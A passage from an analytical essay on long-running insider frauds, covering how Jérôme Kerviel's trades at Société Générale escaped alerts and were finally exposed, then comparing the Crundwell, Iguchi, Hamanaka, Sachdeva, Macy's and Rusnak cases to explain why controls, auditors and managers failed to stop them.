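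Kerviel used part of the profit to cover losses on his hidden bets on shares and to improve his reported results. At the end of 2007 he entered false losses of €1.47 billion against €1.51 billion of gains, which left €39 million for these purposes. He declared trading earnings of €43 million for the year, six times the figure for 2006. The inspectors found no sign that he had taken money from the bank, but he stood to gain a larger bonus. He had received €60,000 for 2006, according to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), and asked for €600,000 for 2007. The bank settled on €300,000.

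### An absent manager and a helpful assistant

Kerviel's direct manager resigned on 11 January 2007 and left two weeks later. The bank did not fill the post until April. In the meantime, the desk's most senior trader signed off most of the monthly results without any real checks, and in March Kerviel approved the results of his own main trading account. His short position grew from €850 million to more than €5 billion during those weeks.

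The vacancy helped Kerviel, but most of the fraud's growth came after the new manager, Éric Cordelle, had arrived. Cordelle had never run a trading desk. He checked each day that the desk's net position was within its limit, which it was because the false trades offset the real ones, but he did not look through the individual trades. He told the court that he had received two hours of training on the system that recorded them and did not know how to use it.

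The inspectors also suspected Kerviel's trading assistant, who belonged to the middle office and was supposed to provide a first check on him. The assistant had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades and seven provisions of more than €50 million each. On 31 December 2007 he sent Kerviel an email whose subject line gave the figure €1,464,129,513, within about 2% of the hidden profit the inspectors later reconstructed. They reasoned that the assistant could not have reached that figure without knowing about the fictitious trades.

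The inspectors had not been able to question Kerviel's assistant, and left it to the courts to decide whether he knew about the fraud. The assistant always denied knowing about the unhedged positions and said he found it inconceivable that anyone would commit billions. Kerviel said that he had given the instructions but that the assistant must have understood their purpose. The appeal court called Kerviel the sole designer of the fraud. Even an innocent assistant would have been useful to Kerviel, because other departments took their questions to the assistant first and could mistake Kerviel's explanations for those of an independent colleague.

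### The alerts

The inspectors found 74 occasions on which control staff had exchanged emails about an anomaly in Kerviel's trading. They linked 39 of these directly to the fraud and believed that following up any of them might have uncovered it.

The most persistent warning signs were accounting differences. Kerviel's false trades appeared in the front office's figures but often not in the accounts, and each month someone had to explain the gap. At the end of March 2007 it was about €95 million. Kerviel falsely explained that when a warrant hit its barrier on the last day of a month, the system could not value it properly until the next month, so he had booked artificial trades as a temporary correction. On 16 April, the employee who handled the gap wrote to her superiors that the trades were "fictitious", by which she meant the harmless placeholders he had described. She told the court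 that she had thought him careless and had never suspected anything more. He had promised her champagne if they resolved the problem. Differences between the bank's books and those of ClickOptions grew from €7 million in January 2007 to more than €1 billion in June. The accountants accepted the explanation that someone had entered the wrong counterparty, and did not tell their superiors.

When staff asked for evidence, Kerviel forged it. *Arrêt de la Cour d'Appel* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2012) lists seven emails that appeared to come from people at other institutions, including BNP Paribas, Deutsche Bank and JPMorgan. He forwarded five between May and July 2007 and the last two on 18 January 2008. The inspectors later searched the email archive and found no trace that he had received any of them.

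Eurex, the exchange where he traded German index futures, wrote to the bank twice in November 2007. Among other things, it asked about the purchase of 6,000 contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, in two hours. The compliance department asked Kerviel for an explanation and forwarded his reply, which included a table of invented warrants. In December the department offered Eurex a conference call, but Eurex did not reply. The appeal court noted that the letters asked mainly about his strategy and were not alarmist, but Kerviel took them more seriously, answering "yes, in jail" when a friend suggested that he take a holiday.

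Other signs went to his managers:

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| In July 2007 his main account borrowed €500 million twice | The head of Delta One asked whether he needed to renew the loans. Kerviel said that a client's repayment had made them unnecessary |
| At the end of 2007 the same account held a cash surplus of at least €1.3 billion | Cordelle noticed in mid-January and asked him to lend the money out, but not where it came from |
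| Brokerage fees reached €6.2 million, or 28% of the account's earnings | No manager analysed them. Kerviel himself asked the middle office why one of his bills was so high |
| In October 2007 three of his share positions took the desk €10 million over its limit | Kerviel answered the email about it, and his manager did not investigate |
| He avoided taking leave | The head of Delta One raised this four times and accepted his references to his father's death |
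| His declared earnings rose sixfold | Cordelle's superior asked him to look into them, and he reported nothing unusual |

FIMAT also opened an inquiry in November 2007 into the rapid growth of the desk that handled Kerviel's orders. Its investigators suggested contacting Société Générale, but FIMAT's management thought this premature.

These signs were less clear at the time than they look in hindsight. According to one witness, Kerviel's books contained about 500,000 transactions, and other accounts in Delta One had cash balances as large as his. The cash surplus and the accounting gaps are harder to excuse, because in each case the sum was large and his colleagues either never asked for an explanation or did not understand the one they got.

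### How a capital calculation exposed him

Kerviel was discovered through eight false forwards that he had entered to cancel out his profit for 2007. He first booked them against ClickOptions, a subsidiary. The monthly comparison with the subsidiary's books would have exposed them, so on 2 January 2008 he asked colleagues to change the counterparty to Baader, a small outside broker.

Regulators require a bank to hold capital in case its counterparties fail to pay. The requirement is low when the two sides have agreed to hand over collateral as the value of their trades changes. Société Générale had no such agreement with Baader. The inspectors list this among the advantages of small counterparties for Kerviel, because nobody expected collateral to change hands on the false trades. But it also meant that the capital calculation would count the bank's whole exposure to Baader.

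On 7 January the daily risk report showed a very large exposure to the broker, and staff suspected an error. The employee who questioned Kerviel later admitted she had not understood his answer. On 9 January he cancelled the trades and had his assistant enter a €1.5 billion provision to hide the profit instead. The alert disappeared from the report, and the risk department considered the matter closed.

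The accountants who calculated the bank's capital needs were working from data sent on 8 January, one day before Kerviel cancelled the trades. On 15 January they found that the eight forwards had added about €3 billion to the division's risk-weighted exposure. Several of them asked Kerviel about the trades by email and telephone but could not follow his replies. At a meeting on 17 January he learned that the problem was the missing collateral agreement. He then said that the true counterparty was Deutsche Bank, which reduced the figure to about €390 million.

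The next day the question reached managers in his own division. One was surprised by the amounts and that a broker would take on such trades, so he went to Kerviel's desk to ask about them. Kerviel sent a forged confirmation. That evening several managers met, and one proposed calling the contact at Deutsche Bank on Saturday. The call showed that the trade did not exist.

Luc François, a member of the crisis team, told the court that Kerviel admitted on Saturday that his email was false and said the accounts held a real profit of €1.4 billion. The team then saw how large his positions had been in 2007. Kerviel told them he had lost the whole profit in January, and François then learned of the current position of about €50 billion. Until that weekend, everyone had been asking about a false loss from the previous year, and nobody had found the open position, which was still losing money.

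The bank sold the position between 21 and 23 January, limiting its sales to a tenth of each market's daily volume. To stop the news from spreading, it did not tell the trader in charge what he was selling, and each evening it entered fictitious trades of its own so that other staff would not notice. Kerviel's lawyers argued that the hurried sale had caused €3.6 billion of the loss, because the position had been down only €2.7 billion a week before the sale. The appeal court replied that the position required another €20 billion of capital, which the bank did not have, and that the loss could have exceeded €18 billion by October 2008.

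The inspectors then searched the bank's equity, bond, currency and commodity trading worldwide for similar frauds. They looked for Kerviel's techniques and for the warning signs he had shown, such as taking little leave or unusual growth in results. They examined 315 employees whose records matched in some way and found no other fraud of the kind, but the search would have missed anyone who hid trades differently. The bank planned to spend more than €100 million on better controls over two years. Rob Davies reported in *Reports highlight SG weaknesses* that these included checks on trades with deferred start dates, and that the outside reviewers, PricewaterhouseCoopers, called the early progress "mixed".

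### Did his superiors know?

According to the appeal court, Kerviel first admitted that the bank had known nothing. Later he said that his managers must have known, then that they had known and had let him continue because he was making money. At the appeal in 2012, he claimed that the whole hierarchy had used him since 2006 to disguise its losses on American mortgages.

Some facts support the milder versions. His managers had watched him make unauthorised same-day bets, and they could open the system that held all his real trades. Martine Orange's *Questions grow over SocGen's 2.2 billion euro tax rebate in Kerviel affair* describes a working document that a financial specialist wrote for prosecutors in May 2008. Given the number of alerts, the specialist thought it "barely plausible" that Cordelle had not known. He quoted the head of surveillance at Eurex, who believed the bank knew about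 the positions because it had paid the margin calls. He added that the bank had an interest in proving a sophisticated fraud, because it could lose a tax rebate of about €2.2 billion if its own controls were to blame. Société Générale said it had never known of the document and accused Kerviel's supporters in the media of harassment.

The inspectors concluded that neither his superiors nor his colleagues knew the size of his positions or how he hid them. That conclusion suited the bank, so it should be treated with caution, but the courts had better evidence for it. Kerviel said his superiors tolerated him because he was profitable, yet he had hidden a profit of €1.4 billion from them and then asked for a bonus based on about €55 million. If they knew about his gains, they must also have known in June 2007 that he had lost €2.5 billion, and still left him in place. Kerviel answered that they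 would have lost their own jobs if anyone had found out. That could explain why one manager kept quiet, but hardly why the whole hierarchy did. The payment of his margin calls is weak evidence that they knew, because the back office paid the calls in a single sum for many traders.

Cordelle may still have suspected smaller breaches and preferred not to look. The courts had to decide whether the bank knew about the fraud, and they ruled consistently on that question. In October 2010 a Paris court convicted Kerviel of breach of trust, forgery and entering false data in a computer system. It sentenced him to five years in prison, two of them suspended, barred him permanently from working in financial markets, and ordered him to pay €4,915,610,154 in damages. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, the sentence and the damages in October 2012.

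In March 2014 the Cour de cassation upheld Kerviel's conviction but overturned the damages. The appeal judges had found that the bank's negligent supervision over more than a year contributed to the loss, but French criminal courts did not then reduce damages for a victim's carelessness when the offence was a deliberate one against property. The Cour de cassation abandoned that rule and held that when several faults produce a loss, judges must decide how much of it each party should bear. It sent the question of damages to the court of appeal in Versailles.

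In September 2016 the Versailles judges confirmed the loss of €4.9 billion and reduced Kerviel's share to €1 million. They were not persuaded that the bank had been his accomplice, remarking that he could not explain why it would have instigated such reckless positions or why he had gone to such lengths to hide them (Dufour, 2016, *Affaire Kerviel*). But they considered the bank's failings too serious to call isolated negligence. They listed many signals that should have alerted Kerviel's superiors, and found that the bank's poor organisation had made the offences possible and delayed their discovery (Dezeuze, 2016, *Faute contre fraude*). They described the bank's failings as managerial choices that favoured risk-taking and said these had played a "major and determining" role in the loss, in words that Kerviel's lawyers later quoted to the Cour de cassation (2021).

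That last case concerned his dismissal. In June 2016 a labour tribunal ruled that the bank had no valid reason to dismiss him and awarded him several sums, including €100,000 for unfair dismissal (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2018). The appeal court overturned the award, holding that the bank's failings did not make his misconduct any less serious. It found no proof that he had meant to harm his employer and concluded that he had acted for money and his career. The Cour de cassation upheld this decision in March 2021. It held that his conviction for breach of trust rested on the finding that he had concealed his trades from the bank, so the labour courts could not decide otherwise.

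## Which insiders lasted longest, and how?

Rita Crundwell stole from the city of Dixon, Illinois, for more than twenty-one years. Toshihide Iguchi concealed bond losses at the Japanese bank Daiwa for about eleven years, and Yasuo Hamanaka hid copper trades at the Japanese trading company Sumitomo for about ten. Sue Sachdeva embezzled from Koss, an American headphone maker, for about five years. Leeson and Kerviel each hid their trades for less than three years. All of these frauds lasted far longer than the typical detected fraud, which runs for about a year.

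### Rita Crundwell's sewer fund

Dixon has about 16,000 inhabitants. Its mayor and commissioners worked part-time and held other jobs, and the city had no accountant on staff, according to Mathieson's *How the Largest Municipal Fraud in U.S. History was Committed in Illinois*. Crundwell joined the finance department in 1970, while still at school, and became comptroller and treasurer in 1983, which put her in charge of all the city's money.

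Crundwell's first known thefts were small. Between 1988 and 1990 she took at least $25,000 from an account for Dixon's Sister City programme, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*. On 18 December 1990 she opened a bank account in the city's name called "RSCDA – Reserve Fund". RSCDA stood for Reserve Sewer Capital Development Account. Dixon had no such fund, and only she could draw on the account.

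Most of the money came from the State of Illinois, which paid Dixon its share of sales, income and fuel taxes. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Rita A. Crundwell*, Crundwell wired the tax money from the account that received it to the Capital Development Fund, a genuine city account. She then wrote cheques on that fund payable to "Treasurer", signed them as treasurer, and deposited them in the RSCDA account. Anyone who saw only the cheques could have concluded that the city was moving money between two of its own funds.

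On 8 September 2009, for example, she paid $350,000 from two other city accounts into the Capital Development Fund and moved it all to the RSCDA account the same day. A false invoice described the transfer as payment for a sewer project that the state had completed in Dixon. She then transferred $225,000 to her horse-breeding business, just in time to cover a cheque she had written a week earlier for a horse named Pizzazzy Lady. Over the years she made 159 false state invoices to show the auditors, about one every seven weeks.

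Crundwell took $181,000 through the account in 1991 and $5.8 million in 2008, her highest year. Her annual theft grew 32-fold in those seventeen years, doubling about every three and a half years. She took $53.7 million in total, an average of more than $2.5 million a year.

The appeals judge Easterbrook (2013) noted in *United States of America v. Rita A. Crundwell* that the thefts averaged 28% of Dixon's budget in the last six years. Mathieson puts the annual budget at $6 million to $8 million, but the two figures can't refer to the same budget, because even 28% of $8 million is only $2.2 million, less than Crundwell's annual average for the whole two decades. Mathieson's figure may leave out part of the city's spending. On either figure, the losses were large enough for everyone in Dixon to feel. The street department shrank from nine workers to six and resurfaced only 65 blocks in ten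 years, and the police went without equipment.

Crundwell sat in the budget meetings where officials discussed these shortages, and she told them that the economy was weak and the state was late with its payments. The American recession that began in December 2007 made the first excuse partly true in 2008, the year she stole the most. The second excuse was especially useful because she was stealing the state's tax payments to the city. Officials who thought the state had not yet sent the money had no reason to look for it in the city's accounts.

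She also needed to explain her wealth, since she owned about 400 horses on a salary of $80,000. Townspeople assumed that the horses, which included 52 world champions, had made her rich, NPR Illinois (2012) reported. Prize money could not have covered the cost of keeping so many champions, according to *Fraud in Dixon Illinois* (Sawayda, 2015), and some people thought she had inherited money. Jim Burke, the mayor, later said he had grown suspicious and asked the city's accountants about her, but they cut him off.

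Those accountants, a firm then called Clifton Gunderson, had audited Dixon for years and also prepared Crundwell's personal tax returns. After new rules in 2005 stopped the firm from auditing the city while also doing its bookkeeping, a sole practitioner in a nearby town signed the audits. The city alleged that Clifton Gunderson kept doing the audit work, while the firm said it had only compiled basic financial information for the sole practitioner. Some of the false invoices were poor forgeries that lacked the state's logo and a contact telephone number. Several misspelled "section", and one was dated 31 November 2004. Auditors examine only a sample of invoices, which is some defence, but Easterbrook thought the spot checks required by auditing standards should have exposed the scheme long before 2012. The two accounting firms and the bank settled with the city for about $40 million.

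Crundwell collected the city's mail herself because the statements for the RSCDA account could have exposed her. When she travelled to horse shows, she had a relative or a colleague collect it and set her letters aside. In 2011 she took twelve weeks of unpaid leave in addition to her four paid weeks. Kathe Swanson, the clerk who stood in for her, usually asked the bank only for statements for the accounts Crundwell had listed. This time Swanson was in a hurry and asked for the statements for all the city's accounts. She found an account she had never heard of, which had been used to buy horses and jewellery, and took the statements to Burke.

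Burke called the FBI, which spent about five months building a case while Crundwell kept stealing. Agents arrested her on 17 April 2012. According to Easterbrook, she first told them she had started in 1999 or 2000 and taken about $10 million, and she admitted the rest only when they confronted her with evidence. She pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced her to 19 years and 7 months in prison.

### Toshihide Iguchi's missing bonds

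Iguchi was a rogue trader who embezzled to pay for his losses. He joined Daiwa's New York branch in 1977 and worked in custody, the back-office department that holds securities for the bank and its customers. In 1984 he also became a trader in US Treasury bonds, but he remained head of the custody department.

Iguchi soon lost money and tried to win it back with unauthorised trades. Dattatreya and Kalmijn (2006), two bankers who reconstructed the case, put the first loss at $200,000 in 1984. Iguchi told a court that it was $50,000 in 1983, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Daiwa Trader Enters Guilty Plea, Implicates Bosses* (1995). He recorded only the profitable parts of his trades in the bank's books. To cover the losing parts, he sold customers' bonds and, from November 1990, Daiwa's own bonds as well.

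Daiwa kept these bonds at another New York bank, Bankers Trust, which sent regular statements of what it held. Suppose Daiwa's books listed 100 bonds and Iguchi had secretly sold ten. The genuine statement would show 90. As head of custody, Iguchi would receive that statement, type a false one showing 100, and give it to the employees who checked statements against Daiwa's books. They would find that everything matched. He used a typewriter at first and later a word processor, and he kept the genuine statements.

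Customers still expected interest on the bonds Iguchi had sold, and they sometimes asked Daiwa to transfer bonds that were no longer there. He met each demand by selling more bonds to pay the interest or buy back what he needed. He sold $377 million of customers' bonds and more than $600 million of the bank's own in about 30,000 unauthorised transactions, roughly eleven per working day. The Independent reported that the last false statement showed $4.6 billion of securities at Bankers Trust, when the true figure was $3.5 billion.

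The $1.1 billion loss averages about $100 million a year, but how it grew over time is uncertain. Dattatreya and Kalmijn give losses of $31 million in 1984 and three times as much in 1987, which an entity in the Cayman Islands helped to disguise. These figures may belong to a different scandal at a separate subsidiary, Daiwa Trust, which the federal agency that insures American bank deposits was investigating. The agency's chair, Ricki Helfer, told the US Senate in *Daiwa Bank and the Supervision of Foreign Banks* (1995) that Daiwa Trust had lost about $97 million between 1984 and 1987 and that managers had hidden the loss through companies in the Cayman Islands.

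Daiwa's managers unintentionally helped Iguchi by deceiving regulators about where the branch's traders worked. They had said that trading took place only at the midtown office, away from the downtown custody department where Iguchi worked. When examiners visited, managers moved the downtown traders to midtown and disguised their room as storage space. American regulators criticised the branch's controls in November 1992 and November 1993, and Iguchi and other officials then led them to believe that he no longer ran both trading and custody. The Federal Reserve (1995) charged that the branch had never changed the arrangement. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, acknowledged that examiners had missed clues, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Greenspan Admits Missing Daiwa ‘Clues’*.

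Time's *A Blown Billion* reports that Iguchi gave a somewhat different account in a letter to the bank's president, saying that a 1993 split between trading and record-keeping had made his losses harder to conceal. Both accounts may be partly true if the split applied to some of his work but left him in charge of the custody records. An Osaka court, ruling in 2000 on a claim by Daiwa's shareholders, identified a more specific failing. According to Yamada's summary of the judgment in *The Daiwa Bank Case*, managers and auditors should have asked Bankers Trust directly what it held. In eleven years of inspections, they had always obtained the statement through the custody department.

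In July 1995, before anyone had caught him, Iguchi wrote a 30-page confession to Akira Fujita, the bank's president in Japan. He later told the court he had feared that the hidden losses, combined with Japan's economic downturn, might endanger the bank. In the letter he also suggested keeping the loss secret, according to the indictment, as reported in American Banker's *Daiwa Said to Cover Up $1B Trading Loss*.

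Fujita received the letter on 24 July, but Daiwa did not inform the Federal Reserve until 18 September. In the meantime Iguchi kept selling customers' bonds so that the branch could pay interest to other customers. He said a senior manager had told him to keep concealing the losses. The bank denied any conspiracy and said it had let him continue because it needed his help to check the trades and feared he might run away or kill himself. But Yamada reports that the Osaka court found the New York manager had forged new Bankers Trust statements during those weeks, which means the bank's managers were by then running Iguchi's scheme themselves. American regulators expelled Daiwa from the country, the bank paid a $340 million fine, and Iguchi was sentenced to four years in prison.

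### Yasuo Hamanaka's copper

Sumitomo bought copper from producers and sold it to manufacturers, mostly in Asia. It used futures to protect itself against price changes. Hamanaka joined the company in 1970 and became head of its copper team in August 1987. The fullest official account of his trading is *In the Matter of Sumitomo Corporation*, a 1998 order by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator. Sumitomo settled without admitting or denying the findings.

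Sumitomo's copper team was losing money before Hamanaka took charge. He and a colleague made speculative futures trades to recover the losses, but these lost money too. Hamanaka kept the trades out of the company's books and recorded them in personal notebooks.

By late 1993 he had turned from betting on the price of copper to trying to control it. He signed contracts with a new copper merchant in New York, which Treasury Today's *The Rise and Fall of Mr Copper* calls Global. Sumitomo agreed to buy about 1.2 million tonnes of copper over four years, at the market price or an agreed minimum, whichever was higher. When the market price was above the minimum, the merchant had to pay Sumitomo 30% of the difference. If the minimum was $2,000 a tonne and the market price was $2,500, Sumitomo paid $2,500 and got back $150. Both firms therefore stood to gain from a higher price. The contracts also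 made it look as if Sumitomo needed enormous amounts of copper for its customers, but the merchant's supplier immediately bought back half of the copper due in 1995 and 1996.

Hamanaka also let the merchant trade in Sumitomo's name and on its credit. He opened accounts for this purpose at several brokers and forged his superiors' signatures on the documents that gave the merchant authority over the accounts.

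In the autumn of 1995 the two firms set out to buy all the copper in the warehouses of the London Metal Exchange. Anyone who has sold copper futures there must either deliver the metal or buy the contract back, so a group that owns all the deliverable metal can set the price. By 24 November Sumitomo held 93% of the warehouse stock through a single broker, and at times the two firms together controlled all of it. The price of copper for immediate delivery rose to more than $300 a tonne above the price for later delivery, and Sumitomo made large profits by selling and lending its copper.

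People outside Sumitomo in the small world of copper trading knew well what Hamanaka was doing, according to Treasury Today. The CFTC began investigating the copper market and Sumitomo's trading in late 1995. Sumitomo moved Hamanaka to another post in May 1996, and on 13 June it told the regulator that it had discovered large unreported losses, according to the CFTC (1996). Copper, which had traded at around $2,800 a tonne, fell below $2,000 after Sumitomo announced his dismissal.

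Sumitomo eventually reported losses of $2.6 billion, part of which came from unwinding the merchant's contracts. A Japanese court sentenced Hamanaka to eight years in prison. The company said he had acted without its knowledge. The CFTC made no finding on that point, but it concluded that Sumitomo officials had overlooked warnings from the market and from Hamanaka's own conduct. His case is weaker evidence than Crundwell's for how long one person can deceive an employer, because nobody established how far Sumitomo was deceived.

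### Sue Sachdeva's credit card

Sachdeva was vice-president of finance at Koss, a family-run company in Milwaukee. From 2004 she used its money to buy clothes, jewellery and other luxuries. She paid mainly by wiring company money to American Express to settle her personal card bills, and by ordering cashier's cheques (which a bank issues and guarantees) made out to shops. On some cheques she used the shop's initials, so a payment to Saks Fifth Avenue was made out to "S.F.A. Inc."

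According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Koss required its chief executive to approve any invoice of $5,000 or more. Wire transfers and cashier's cheques bypassed the invoice system, so Sachdeva could send large sums without his approval. A senior accountant who reported to her helped hide the missing cash with false entries in the books.

By the company's count, Sachdeva took about $2.2 million in the year to June 2005 and $8.5 million in the year to June 2009, when Koss had sales of about $38 million. She took roughly $10 million more in the next six months. In December 2009 American Express noticed that a company was paying the very large bills on her personal card, and alerted Koss. Prosecutors put her total thefts at about $34 million, and in 2010 a judge sentenced her to eleven years in prison.

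### The delivery expenses at Macy's

In November 2024 the American department store chain Macy's postponed its quarterly results because it had found a problem in its accounts. One employee, who was responsible for recording the cost of delivering small packages, had been understating it since late 2021 through accruals, which are entries for costs that a company has incurred but not yet paid. Macy's eventually put the hidden expenses at $151 million, about 3.5% of the $4.36 billion in delivery costs it recorded over the same period.

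Nobody took any money in the Macy's case. Macy's had paid its delivery companies in full, and its investigation found no sign that the employee had acted for personal gain. The employee reportedly told investigators that the later entries were meant to hide an initial accounting mistake. Iguchi's fraud similarly began with a small loss that he did not want to admit. Concealment can therefore grow for years even when the person responsible has no plan to exploit the company.

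### Why some schemes lasted longer

These cases make it possible to check the expectation that embezzlers last longer and rogue traders do more damage each month.

| Insider | Time hidden | Amount | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crundwell | 21 years | $53.7m stolen | $0.2m |
| Iguchi | about 11 years | $1.1bn lost | $8m |
| Hamanaka | about 10 years | $2.6bn lost | $22m |
| Sachdeva | about 5 years | $34m stolen | $0.5m |
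| Macy's employee | about 3 years | $151m of costs hidden | $4m |

The traders did far more damage per month, and the averages were even higher for Leeson (about £26 million) and Kerviel (about €160 million). The cases support the expectation about duration less clearly, because although Crundwell lasted longest, Iguchi and Hamanaka each lasted about twice as long as Sachdeva.

Slow growth explains part of the difference. Crundwell's annual theft took seventeen years to grow 32-fold, while Kerviel's hidden position grew by about the same factor between late January and the end of June 2007. Sachdeva's annual theft almost quadrupled in four years. Iguchi's hidden loss grew much faster than that, doubling about every eleven months to grow more than 5,000-fold in eleven years, but he still outlasted Sachdeva, partly because Daiwa was so large. Time magazine put the bank's assets at $197 billion,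 and his loss was about half of one per cent of that.

Crundwell's thefts, by contrast, took more than a quarter of Dixon's budget, so a long-lived fraud need not be small relative to its host. Dixon could survive the loss because a city can put off repairing its roads, whereas a bank has to meet a margin call in full and on time. Each year's shortage was also only a little worse than the last, so officials came to regard it as normal.

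All the long-lasting insiders controlled the records that would have exposed them, or kept their dealings out of those records. That control was probably necessary, but it cannot explain why they lasted longer than Leeson, who had it too. Plausible excuses do not explain the difference either, since Kerviel had an answer for almost every question and his explanations were more sophisticated than Crundwell's. But Crundwell's excuse, that the state was late with its payments, had the advantage that she could reuse it every year.

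The cases differ more clearly in whether anyone outside the host had a claim on the missing money. Nobody outside Dixon was waiting for the money Crundwell took. Iguchi faced outside claims, but they were small and came at predictable times. If the customers' $377 million in missing bonds paid 8% interest, for example, he had to find about $30 million a year. Leeson had to cover each day's loss in full, usually by the next day.

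Insiders also differed in whether they had to maintain old lies. Once Crundwell had recorded a theft as spending on a sewer, the city's books balanced and she could largely forget about it. Iguchi had to forge every new statement for as long as the bonds were missing. Helfer observed that such schemes usually need the constant presence of the person running them, which is why bank regulators want staff to take two uninterrupted weeks of leave. Crundwell could spend months away at horse shows, as long as someone reliable collected the mail. The hidden costs at Macy's also accumulated from quarter to quarter, which may help explain why that concealment lasted only about three years even though no outsider was missing any money.

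Hamanaka fits this pattern least well. He traded futures, as Leeson did, and his losses were far larger. His positions came to dominate a world market, and other traders knew about them. He still lasted about a decade. Sumitomo's credit let him carry losses that would have ruined a smaller firm. Unlike Leeson and Iguchi, he could also push the price in his own favour for a time, and so reduce losses that the market should have exposed.

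## Why did managers, auditors and controls not stop them?

All the hosts in these cases had controls, and the controls failed in three ways. Sometimes the host had no check at the point where the insider hid something, as at Société Générale, which did not examine cancelled trades. Sometimes a check existed but the insider could defeat it or carried it out himself, as Iguchi did when he handled the statements for Daiwa's bonds. And sometimes a check revealed a problem but someone accepted a false explanation, as managers at Barings did over the missing £50 million. All three kinds of failure occurred at both Allfirst, a bank in Baltimore, and UBS in London.

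### John Rusnak's imaginary options

In 1993 Allfirst, an American subsidiary of Allied Irish Banks (AIB), hired John Rusnak, who said he could profit from small price differences between currency options and the currencies themselves. Most of his real trades were simple bets, many of them on the Japanese yen rising. He lost heavily in about 1997 and began to fake options trades to hide the losses. They had reached $691 million when the bank caught him in February 2002.

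The fullest account is the *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (2002), by the consultancy Promontory Financial Group and the law firm Wachtell Lipton. It is usually called the Ludwig report, after Promontory's head, Eugene Ludwig. The banks' boards commissioned it and gave the two firms about a month. The investigators called their findings preliminary because they could not compel testimony and Rusnak refused to talk to them.

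Rusnak entered his false options in pairs. To hide a loss of $10 million, for example, he would record selling an option to a bank in Tokyo for $10 million and buying another from the same bank at the same price, so no cash changed hands. The option he had "sold" expired that evening and dropped off the books. The one he had "bought" did not expire for a month, so it stayed on the books as an asset worth $10 million, which offset the loss. When the month was up, he replaced it with a new pair.

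These trades made no sense. An option with a month to run should cost more than one that expires the same day. The option he had supposedly sold was also already profitable for its buyer, so no real bank would have let it lapse. Nobody noticed, because Allfirst produced no report of options that expired on the day they began.

Allfirst required its back office to confirm every trade with the counterparty. Rusnak forged confirmations at first, but after September 1998 he rarely needed to. He had apparently persuaded the clerk responsible that a pair of trades whose payments cancelled out did not need to be confirmed. To confirm them, the clerk would have had to telephone Asia in the middle of the night.

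Rusnak also supplied some of the figures that colleagues used to check him. They valued his trades at current exchange rates, which in 2000 came from the data service Reuters through his own computer. A risk analyst who asked why learned that Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for a separate feed to the back office. "This is a failed procedure," she wrote in July 2000, adding that traders could manipulate the rates. In early 2001 she and a colleague obtained the spreadsheet and found that the figures for the yen and the euro, the currencies Rusnak traded most, did not come straight from Reuters. The back office did not start using a safer method until October. Nobody checked whether he had falsified past rates, and AIB's experts later found that he had.

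He defeated the main limit on his risk in a similar way. Allfirst measured risk by simulating 1,000 possible movements in the currency markets and taking the tenth-worst loss for his portfolio, which had to stay below $1.55 million. The employee who did the calculation took some of her data from Rusnak's computer, including a list of trades he had supposedly made after the day's cut-off time. He invented late trades that cancelled out his real positions. AIB's staff later found such entries on 52 of the 58 days they sampled, and sometimes he left the same one in place for three days running. Comparing the list with the next day's records would have exposed him. The two weeks of leave that regulators want bank staff to take did not help, because Allfirst let Rusnak keep trading from his own computer while he was on holiday.

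Unlike Leeson, Rusnak did not have to meet daily margin calls. From 1999 he did most of his real trading through prime brokerage accounts, in which one large bank settles a client's trades with everyone else. His accounts settled once a month and required no collateral in between, which helps explain why his fraud lasted nearly five years. In 2001 his managers told him to use less of the bank's money. He raised $300 million elsewhere by selling five genuine options on terms that effectively made them loans, then recorded false repurchases to remove the debt from the bank's books. The hidden loss grew from $90 million at the end of 1999 to $301 million a year later and $674 million at the end of 2001.

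Several people did raise alarms. In 1999 the back office complained that it could not confirm trades in the prime brokerage accounts, but Rusnak and his supervisors replied that it did not understand how the accounts worked. David Cronin, the bank's treasurer, suspended Rusnak's use of the accounts for a while, then let him resume after the supervisors agreed to review every trade. The investigators found no evidence that the supervisors did so. In March 2000 Citibank asked AIB whether Allfirst could cover a payment of more than $1 billion. AIB's staff learned that Citibank owed Allfirst a larger sum, and nobody asked why the positions were so big. When someone in the market warned AIB in May 2001 about very heavy trading, Cronin assured AIB's chief executive that daily turnover averaged $159 million. From June Cronin received reports showing turnover of nearly $4 billion on some days, but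 Rusnak continued for another seven months.

Other warnings were not followed up because departments were confused about who should investigate them. Rusnak once exceeded a $100 million limit on dealings with UBS by $86 million, and the breach was recorded as "trader error". The middle office and the credit department each believed that investigating such breaches was the other's job.

Internal auditors missed the false trades through bad luck that they could easily have avoided. In August 2000 they checked whether the back office had confirmed a sample of 25 trades. Only one was a currency option, and it was genuine, although about half of the 63 options on the books were false. Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell Lipton calculated that checking two options would have given the auditors about a 75% chance of finding a false one, and checking five would have raised it above 95%.

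A back-office supervisor finally exposed Rusnak by insisting on the rule that trades be confirmed. In December 2001 he noticed two unconfirmed trades on the clerk's desk and, by his own account, told the clerk to confirm all such trades from then on. On 30 January 2002 he discovered that the clerk had not done so and had him phone the Asian banks that night. The banks did not recognise the options. Rusnak produced twelve written confirmations with counterfeit logos, which investigators later found on his computer in a file labelled "fake docs". His manager, Bob Ray, agreed that the confirmations looked odd but warned that if Rusnak resigned, the loss of his profits would mean job cuts in the back office. Rusnak did not come to work the following Monday.

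Michael Buckley, AIB's chief executive, believed Rusnak must have had help from outside the bank, according to The Irish Times. The investigators thought this possible, but they had been unable to talk to the traders Rusnak dealt with.

### Kweku Adoboli and the bank that had been warned

Kweku Adoboli worked in London for the Swiss bank UBS, on a desk that traded exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are investment funds whose shares trade on a stock exchange. He used index futures to make bets far above his limits. UBS (2011) put the loss at $2.3 billion.

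UBS had studied this kind of fraud after Kerviel was exposed. According to the *Final Notice* (2012) from the FSA, the British regulator, a review the bank completed in July 2008 found no weakness that a rogue trader could systematically exploit for long. But it noted that reports on cancelled and amended trades were ineffective, that supervisors lacked useful information and that control staff did not challenge traders enough. It also suggested a separate review of the ETF business, where the later investigation found hidden, unauthorised trading from December 2008. Two years after that, a follow-up review concluded that UBS had dealt with the weaknesses and did not need to review the ETF business, because a recent internal audit had covered the desk.

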